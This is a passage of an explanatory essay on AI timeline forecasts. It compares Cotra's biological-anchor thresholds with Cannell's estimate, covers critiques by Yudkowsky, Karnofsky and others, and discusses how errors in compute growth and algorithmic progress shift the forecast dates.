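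### Why Cannell's date is earlier

In 2022, Jacob Cannell gave a 75% chance of AGI by 2032. His threshold was 1e25 FLOP, his estimate of the computation in a human lifetime, which includes the factor of 100 for sparse activity. He noted that NVIDIA's H100, a chip about to go on sale, could do this much computation in fewer than 1,000 chip-years. He estimated that this would cost a few tens of millions of dollars, similar to the cost of the large models developers were already training.

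The threshold formula alone would give an even earlier date. Training PaLM took 2.5e24 FLOP in 2022, and with fourfold annual growth the largest run would pass 1e25 FLOP about a year later. Cannell expected human-level AI between 2026 and 2032 because he allowed for slower progress in chips and treated the threshold as a band about a factor of ten wide. He thought AGI would most likely arrive after the first projects entered the band and before most large projects had passed it. He expected researchers to find any new algorithms they needed once many teams could afford experiments on this scale.

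Cannell and Cotra both assume that a human-level model runs at about 1e16 FLOP per second, so the brain estimate doesn't explain the gap between their dates. They disagree about how much experience the model needs. Dividing each threshold by 1e16 FLOP per second gives the length of the training in subjective time:

| Threshold | Training compute | Experience, in 32-year lifetimes |
|---|---|---|
| Cannell | 1e25 FLOP | 1 |
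| Cotra, lifetime | 1e28 FLOP | 1,000 |
| Cotra, short horizon | 1e31 FLOP | 1 million |
| Cotra, medium horizon | 3e34 FLOP | 3 billion |
| Cotra, long horizon | 1e38 FLOP | 10 trillion |

Cannell expects good learning methods to get useful feedback from nearly every moment of experience, as he thinks brains do, so he doesn't use a horizon length. Cotra's lifetime hypothesis is the closest to his view, but she gives it only 5% weight, and its threshold is 1,000 times higher than his. The enormous amounts of text that language models need support her doubts about learning from a single lifetime, but not a training run of three billion lifetimes, which also depends on her assumptions about horizon length.

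One reader of Cannell's article pointed out that Cotra's model also gives a date in the 2020s, like Cannell's, if the user chooses less cautious values for the AI model's size, the horizon length and algorithmic progress. Cotra's own weights make such a date unlikely.

A forecaster can also keep the formula without basing T on the brain. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the coding tasks that models can complete by how long a skilled person would need for them. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses these measurements to estimate how much effective compute (training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms) an AI would need to replace a company's programmers. METR calls its measure a time horizon, but it is different from Cotra's horizon length.

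### How far does an error move the date?

If T is wrong by a factor of ten, the date moves by 1 ÷ log(g) years, using logarithms to base 10. At 3.6-fold growth a year, that is

1 ÷ log(3.6) ≈ 1.8 years

and at 10.7-fold growth it is about one year. The faster rate may look extreme, but effective compute would grow that quickly if training compute grew fivefold a year and algorithms became slightly more than twice as efficient.

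The next table starts from GPT-3, which used 3.1e23 FLOP in 2020, and shows how long effective compute would take to reach each threshold:

| Threshold | Years at 3.6-fold growth | Years at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Cannell, 1e25 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Lifetime, 1e28 | 8.1 | 4.4 |
| Short horizon, 1e31 | 13.5 | 7.3 |
| Genome, 3e33 | 18.0 | 9.7 |
| Medium horizon, 3e34 | 19.7 | 10.7 |
| Long horizon, 1e38 | 26.1 | 14.1 |
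| Evolution, 1e41 | 31.5 | 17.0 |

Training compute takes about 22 years to grow by twelve orders of magnitude at the slower rate and 12 years at the faster one, and this is slightly less than the distance between the lifetime and evolution thresholds. Cannell's threshold and Cotra's medium-horizon threshold differ by a factor of three billion, but the resulting forecast dates are only 17 years apart at the slower rate and 9 years apart at the faster one.

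The choice of growth rate can shift the forecast date as much as a very large error in T. Training compute reaches the medium-horizon threshold in 2040 at the slower rate and in 2031 at the faster one. At the slower rate, T would have to be 100,000 times too high to shift the date by the same nine years. Growth in compute can also stop, and if spending levels off before the largest training run reaches T, a tenfold error in T could delay the date by much more than two years.

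Errors in the brain estimate have a larger effect in Cotra's method than in Cannell's. Cannell multiplies the brain's speed by a fixed length of time, so a tenfold error in speed makes T ten times too high or too low. In Cotra's neural-network hypotheses, a faster brain also implies a model with more parameters, which needs more data, so the same error changes T by a factor of 10^1.8, or about 63. Going from one end of Carlsmith's range for the brain to the other, 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, would move Cotra's dates by about 13 years at the slower growth rate and 7 at the faster one. Going across her range for horizon length, one second to 32 years, would move them by 16 years at the slower rate and 9 at the faster one.

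## How have the forecasts fared, and what did their critics get right?

In 1988, Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing speed. Supercomputers passed it before his target date of 2010, but human-level AI did not follow. Ajeya Cotra's median forecast of about 2050 is still far off, so for now we can check only her inputs. She was nearly right about the size of the largest training run in 2025, but she greatly underestimated how quickly algorithms would improve. Some of her critics pointed to that weakness early on. Others thought no choice of inputs could make this kind of forecast work.

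### Do machines have to compute as brains do?

In 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that forecasters should discard dates based on biology instead of trying to improve them. He wrote most of the argument as imagined conversations with forecasters from 1988 to 2020. Its main steps are:

1. The amount of a resource that one system uses is a guide to what another will need only if both use it in similar ways.
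2. Brains and AI systems use computation in very different ways.
3. The computation needed for human-level AI falls as researchers learn more, and nobody can graph how fast their knowledge grows or how much it lowers the requirement.
4. A count of the brain's operations is therefore almost useless for predicting when such an AI will arrive.

Yudkowsky supports the first step with an analogy to energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI would arrive in the year computers could first draw 20 watts. He thinks operations seem a better basis for a forecast only because we know less about how brains use operations than about how they use energy.

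For the second step, Yudkowsky points out that a typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so anything a person recognises in a fraction of a second can take no more than about 100 steps in sequence. The brain compensates by running billions of cells in parallel. A fast chip can imitate this by doing the operations one after another, but a slow parallel machine can't always split up sequential work, because some steps need the results of earlier ones. He was confident that a good enough programmer could match a human mind with fewer operations than the brain uses.

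The energy analogy is weaker than it looks, because newer chips can train the same model with far less energy, whereas an equal cut in training compute would produce a worse model. Researchers also took some ideas for AI systems from the brain, so the two designs are not independent. But neither point shows how close the compute requirements of brains and AI systems are, which a forecaster needs to know to set a date.

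Yudkowsky's imagined Moravec replies that even an error of three orders of magnitude would move his date by only ten years. (The shift would be 15 years if computing speed doubled every 18 months.) Yudkowsky answers that the bigger problem was Moravec's assumption that people with enough hardware would soon know what to do with it. In 1988, a programmer might write a search algorithm for chess, run it, and have a chess program. Moravec couldn't have known that developers would later use vastly more computation to train a program than to run it. Yudkowsky thought Cotra was in the same position, because her estimates of parameters and training examples might not apply to whatever design succeeds first.

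He suggested that people who still wanted to use biology treat evolution and a single brain as two ends of a scale. Researchers who knew almost nothing about intelligence might have to repeat evolution, which he estimated would take about 1e43 operations. Gradient descent, the standard method of training a network by many small changes to its weights, had already reduced the requirement by about ten orders of magnitude. Further discoveries should bring it closer to the computation of one brain. One can infer from this the direction of the error in Cotra's thresholds, but not a date.

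Yudkowsky also noted that Cotra's median was 30 years away, which is where forecasters have supposedly always placed human-level AI. Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, replied that past forecasts fit this pattern only loosely. He added that "a few decades" may turn out to have been a good forecast in 1988.

Yudkowsky's expectations have a mixed record. He suspected that a GPT-style model scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Later models have improved much further, but developers also changed how they train them, so these models aren't a clear test of his prediction. In his 2026 review for Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander finds no change of method since 2020 as large as the one Yudkowsky seemed to predict. The closest came in 2024, when developers introduced models that do much more computation while answering. But Yudkowsky also argued that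 if deep learning was going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find something faster before then. Alexander thinks he was basically right about the date, because deep learning itself turned out to be faster.

### A bound on the date

In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agrees with most of the specific criticisms of Cotra's method but still finds it useful. He contrasts it with a climate model, which tries to include every major influence on temperature, whereas Cotra's method leaves out influences that are almost certain to matter. It treats compute as the only obstacle, but developers also need researchers, data, and some way to let a model practise a task a huge number of times.

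He also doubts that one giant training run will produce transformative AI. He expects narrow systems to spread through the economy and attract money and data, which developers will then use to build broader ones. Eventually, a combination of systems might automate enough of science and technology to be transformative.

Karnofsky therefore uses Cotra's results to decide which probabilities are reasonable:

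| Transformative AI by | His probability | Range he finds understandable | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% | There may be enough compute, but several uncertain things have to go right |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% | Developers could afford nearly the largest training runs anyone might need |
| 2100 | About two in three | One in three to 90% | Developers could afford as much computation as all animals in history performed |

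These numbers come from judgement as well as calculation. For example, Karnofsky would be "mildly surprised" if transformative AI hadn't arrived by 2060. He would normally translate that into a probability of 60% to 65%, but he lowers it to 50% because he thinks such an unusual claim carries a burden of proof.

The argument for a bound is that a method needing less compute can only bring the date forward. If developers could build transformative AI with a compute-heavy method in 2060, someone will probably have built it by then, by that method or a better one. Yudkowsky objected that the compute-heavy method might never work, in which case the compute it requires wouldn't give a bound. Karnofsky accepted that this was possible but thought that something fairly close to existing designs would probably work with enough compute. The continued improvement of deep learning since 2021 is evidence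 for his view.

The near end of Karnofsky's range has held up less well. He had little sympathy for anyone who gave transformative AI more than a 50% chance by 2036. By February 2026, according to Alexander, the dates under discussion ran from the late 2020s to the 2040s, which means many forecasters must have put the chance above 50%. Karnofsky based his view of available compute on Cotra's growth rates, so his bound on early dates was open to the same error as her median.

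### How much depends on hardware?

The blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's model was mostly an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law would continue. Moore's law is the long-running trend of fitting more transistors on a chip, which has made computing cheaper. If computing gets cheaper forever, developers will eventually be able to afford enough computation to reach any threshold, even the amount needed to repeat evolution, so the details of the anchors would add little.

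Alexander replies that every forecast has background assumptions and that Cotra's model still does something useful by working out what follows from them. So far, cheaper hardware has also been a small part of the story. John Crox, who updated a successor to Cotra's model in 2025, used Epoch AI's estimate that each dollar buys 35% to 60% more computation every year. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, hardware prices contribute between

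log(1.35) ÷ log(10.7) ≈ 13% and log(1.6) ÷ log(10.7) ≈ 20%

of the growth, measured in orders of magnitude. The rest comes from higher spending, longer training runs and better algorithms.

The objection would become more serious if transformative AI did not arrive soon. Crox thought compute could keep growing at its current pace until about 2030 at the latest, and in his central scenario growth slows from 2025. To keep up the pace beyond 2030, each leading company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres for training, and roughly as much again to serve its customers. Once spending levels off, a forecast depends much more on cheaper chips and better algorithms.

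Nostalgebraist also criticized Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress for relying mainly on one paper about image classifiers. This was a smaller criticism, but it turned out to be more important. Cotra herself wrote that she had spent less time on that estimate than on any other main part of her model.

### Which inputs were wrong?

Alexander concludes that the choice of anchors mattered little and that the growth rate made most of the difference. By his figures, Cotra and her successor Tom Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it actually grew 10.7-fold. The actual rate is the product of two estimates from Epoch AI:

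3.6 (physical compute) × 3.0 (better algorithms) ≈ 10.7

The small difference comes from rounding. But 3.6 appears here as the growth in physical compute alone, so it is odd that the forecasters' figure for total growth is exactly the same. It also doesn't fit their published results. To get from GPT-3 to Cotra's medium-horizon threshold of 3e34 FLOP in 30 years, effective compute would have to grow by an average factor of

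(3e34 ÷ 3.1e23)^(1/30) ≈ 2.3 a year

Crox gives 2.5 for the default settings of Davidson's model and about 12 for the growth Epoch AI measured. The forecasters' error was therefore probably larger than Alexander's numbers imply.

Alexander is right that Cotra did well on physical compute. Her assumptions implied that the largest training run of 2025 would use about 4e26 FLOP, and Grok 4 used about 5e26. Her error up to 2025 was almost entirely in algorithms. She expected them to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, and Epoch AI's estimate is 3.0. Over five years, this adds up to a factor of

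(3.0 ÷ 1.3)^5 ≈ 65

Davidson's default settings were also too low for growth in physical compute. Dividing his total growth of 2.5-fold a year by 1.3 for algorithms leaves about 1.9-fold for physical compute, compared with at least fourfold in the data Crox used. Faster algorithms account for only a little more than half of Davidson's error.

The claim that the anchors mattered little is true of Cotra's median because she put equal weight on either side of the medium-horizon hypothesis. The hypotheses with lower thresholds have 35% of the weight, and those with higher thresholds, including the possibility that none of her hypotheses is right, also have 35%. Removing both groups leaves the median almost unchanged. The median would have moved a lot if she had put most of the weight on one side, as Jacob Cannell did when he chose a threshold of 1e25 FLOP.

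### Where the date of 2030 comes from

Davidson's 2023 model starts from the same kind of threshold as Cotra's and adds a feedback loop. As AI systems learn to do more of the work, they speed up research on chips and algorithms and attract more investment, which leads to better AI systems. In a summary of the model, Open Philanthropy gives the example of one FLOP with 2025 algorithms being worth ten with 2020 algorithms, which implies an improvement of about 1.6-fold a year. At Epoch AI's rate of threefold a year, one FLOP would be worth about 240 after five years. Davidson assumes that developers reach AGI by improving and enlarging current kinds of AI systems, without a completely new method.

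Davidson's default threshold for AI that can do all economically valuable tasks is 1e36 FLOP with 2022 algorithms. His central estimate is that going from 1% to 20% of those tasks takes two orders of magnitude more effective compute, and going from 20% to 100% takes another four.

According to Alexander, Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into this model and got AGI in 2030. In fact, Crox made two changes. Besides raising the growth rate, he lowered the threshold to 2e32 FLOP, because AI could already do some useful research. He guessed that the systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of the work in AI research and development, and estimated that they had used about 1e27 effective FLOP. On Davidson's scale, they would then need about 5.3 orders of magnitude more to automate everything:

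1e27 × 10^5.3 ≈ 2e32 FLOP

Crox reports the date of full automation with each change separately and with both together:

| | Davidson's growth rate | Epoch AI's growth rates |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's threshold, 1e36 FLOP | About 2040 | Late 2034 |
| Crox's threshold, 2e32 FLOP | 2032 | Late 2028 |

The faster growth rate brings the date forward by five or six years on its own, and the lower threshold by eight. Crox then allowed for slower future growth and considered several scenarios, which gave dates from 2026 to 2035, with an average of 2030. With the original threshold, the model still gives a date in the mid-2030s, so the recomputed date doesn't support the view that only the growth rate needed correcting.

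The lower threshold depends on the share of research work that AI could automate, which Crox admits is hard to estimate from data. He considered anything from 1% to 10% plausible. METR had found that the best AI systems of late 2024 could match researchers who spent about four hours on a machine-learning engineering problem, but we can't infer from this what share of a researcher's job the systems could do. In Crox's most aggressive scenario, AI would automate all tasks by the end of 2026, which looks out of reach with less than three months to go.

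### How reliable are measures of algorithmic progress?

Cotra's estimate is based on a paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who compared six image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019. They trained each one until it was as accurate as AlexNet and recorded the compute it took. The best classifier of 2019 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the compute required had halved about every 16 months, or fallen by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

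Cotra then chose a slower rate. She reasoned that many researchers had been trying to improve performance on this one benchmark, whereas nobody could yet measure progress on a transformative model. She also thought such a model might need separate advances in language, vision and movement. She acknowledged that others might reasonably adjust the rate the other way. If she had kept the paper's rate, her error in algorithmic progress, measured in orders of magnitude, would have been about a third smaller.

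The other two-thirds is the gap between 1.7 and Epoch AI's 3.0, which Alexander attributes to the choice of task. Later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks. Researchers have already found most of the large savings on an easy task such as matching AlexNet, but there is still a lot to gain at the frontier. If he is right, a single rate for algorithmic progress is an average over tasks, and nobody knows which tasks are most like building a transformative AI.

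A deeper problem with treating better algorithms as a multiplier on compute is that it implies someone with old algorithms and enough extra hardware could match any new result. Yudkowsky tested this idea on AlphaGo, which beat a top professional Go player in 2016. At roughly the rate of algorithmic progress Cotra assumed, a programmer using 2006 methods should have been able to reach professional-level Go with only 8 to 16 times as much compute. He found this absurd, because researchers in 2006 could barely train networks with more than a few layers. If algorithms instead improved threefold each year, the factor over those ten years would be 3^10, or about 59,000. That is less absurd, but perhaps no amount of compute would have been enough with the older methods, in which case the improvement can't be expressed as a finite multiple of compute.

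These doubts affect the forecast less than one might expect, as long as physical compute keeps growing. Starting again from GPT-3 in 2020, with physical compute growing 3.6-fold a year, the medium-horizon threshold comes within reach in these years:

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Growth in effective compute | Year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3, close to Cotra's assumption | 4.7-fold | 2036 |
| 1.7, from image classifiers | 6.1-fold | 2034 |
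| 3.0, Epoch AI's estimate | 10.7-fold | 2031 |

All three dates are well before 2050, partly because this calculation assumes that spending growth never slows, whereas in Cotra's model it does. Her late date therefore came from her assumptions about spending after 2025 as well as those about algorithms.

Two years after Cotra's report, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed. He also criticised the model for using single values for quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress. A range of values would have given more probability to early dates, and might have drawn attention to the input that most needed work.

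### What does it mean that models have passed a human lifetime?

The middle estimate of a human lifetime's compute is 1e24 FLOP, and Grok 4's training run used about 500 times that much. Models still can't do everything that people can, so a lifetime's worth of compute is not enough to match people with current methods.

Perhaps the threshold was simply too low. A lifetime total leaves out whatever evolution contributed, and Cotra's own lifetime threshold, 1e28 FLOP, is about 10,000 times higher. Whether developers have passed it depends on how we measure algorithmic progress, because she defined it for the algorithms of 2020. Grok 4's equivalent in 2020 terms is

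5e26 × 3.0^5 ≈ 1.2e29 FLOP with Epoch AI's rate

5e26 × 1.3^5 ≈ 1.9e27 FLOP with Cotra's rate

Grok 4 is more than ten times above the threshold at Epoch AI's rate, so the lifetime hypothesis has probably failed. But nobody had reached the threshold by mid-2025 at Cotra's rate. Her short-horizon threshold of 1e31 is a more important test, because she gave that hypothesis 20% of the weight and the lifetime hypothesis 5%. If effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year, the largest run will reach 1e31 in about 2027.

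Alexander considers the shortest horizon already ruled out, because AI can do most tasks that take people seconds and is still not AGI. He seems to confuse METR's time horizon with Cotra's horizon length, which concerns feedback during training. If a model trained mostly to predict the next word can do work that takes a person an hour, that is evidence that training with short horizons can teach a model to do much longer tasks. Newer models also practise on longer tasks, so their abilities don't show whether short horizons are enough.

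Another explanation is that current algorithms learn less efficiently than the brain. The huge amounts of text that language models need suggest this. Whether this is the reason or the threshold was too low, developers for now need more compute than a brain uses. If inefficient learning is the whole explanation and the gap is 500-fold, algorithms that improve threefold a year would close it in less than six years. If the extra compute instead makes up for something that brains inherit, the gap might close more slowly, or developers might find a way to copy what is missing.

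Yudkowsky's position suggests that matching total computation was never the right test. A model trained mainly on text may answer more law and chemistry questions correctly than any person and still fail at visual puzzles that children can solve. With such uneven abilities, AI may be far ahead of people on some tasks before it catches up on others, so there may be no point at which the two are equal. This explanation best fits the pattern of successes and failures, but it is compatible with almost any date for transformative AI.

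### What forecasters use now

Recent forecasts rely more on what AI systems can do than on how brains work. The best-known measure of this is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. It grew about threefold a year before 2024 and has grown roughly tenfold a year since then.

The calculation has the same form as Cotra's, with hours in place of FLOP. When Alexander wrote his review, the best models were close to a horizon of one day. The AI Futures Project had guessed that AI would need a horizon of a few weeks to a few months before it could seriously speed up its own development. Getting from 8 hours to three months of full-time work, or about 500 hours, takes

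log(500 ÷ 8) ÷ log(10) ≈ 1.8 years at the recent rate

log(500 ÷ 8) ÷ log(3) ≈ 3.8 years at the older rate

This method has the advantage that forecasters can observe both the starting point and the growth. But the threshold is still a guess, as it was for Cotra. The tasks are also tidier than most real work, so a model that reaches three months on METR's scale might not be able to do three months of a researcher's job.

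Other forecasters measure how much AI already speeds up AI research, because a large speed-up would make every other trend unreliable. Crox's estimate of the share of research that AI can automate is an early attempt to use such information. Some extrapolate the revenue of AI companies, which shows how much customers will pay for the systems' work but also depends on prices and competition. Others survey experts, who can consider factors that no graph includes but may be relying on the same few trends.

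Some forecasts still use estimates of the brain's computation. Davidson's default threshold follows Cotra's, and GATE, a later economic model from Epoch AI, sets its training requirement in a similar way. Epoch AI describes another of its forecasts as most similar to Cotra's. That forecast keeps her calculation of how much compute developers will be able to afford, but replaces her anchors with a compute requirement based on scaling laws, which describe the measured relationship between a language model's training compute and how well it predicts text.

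Alexander thinks Cotra's median is probably earlier now than the 2040 she gave in her 2022 update, which kept the framework and changed the inputs. Someone who accepts Yudkowsky's argument would see little value in that change, while people who think compute is the main obstacle would say the model worked as intended, since better evidence produced an earlier date.
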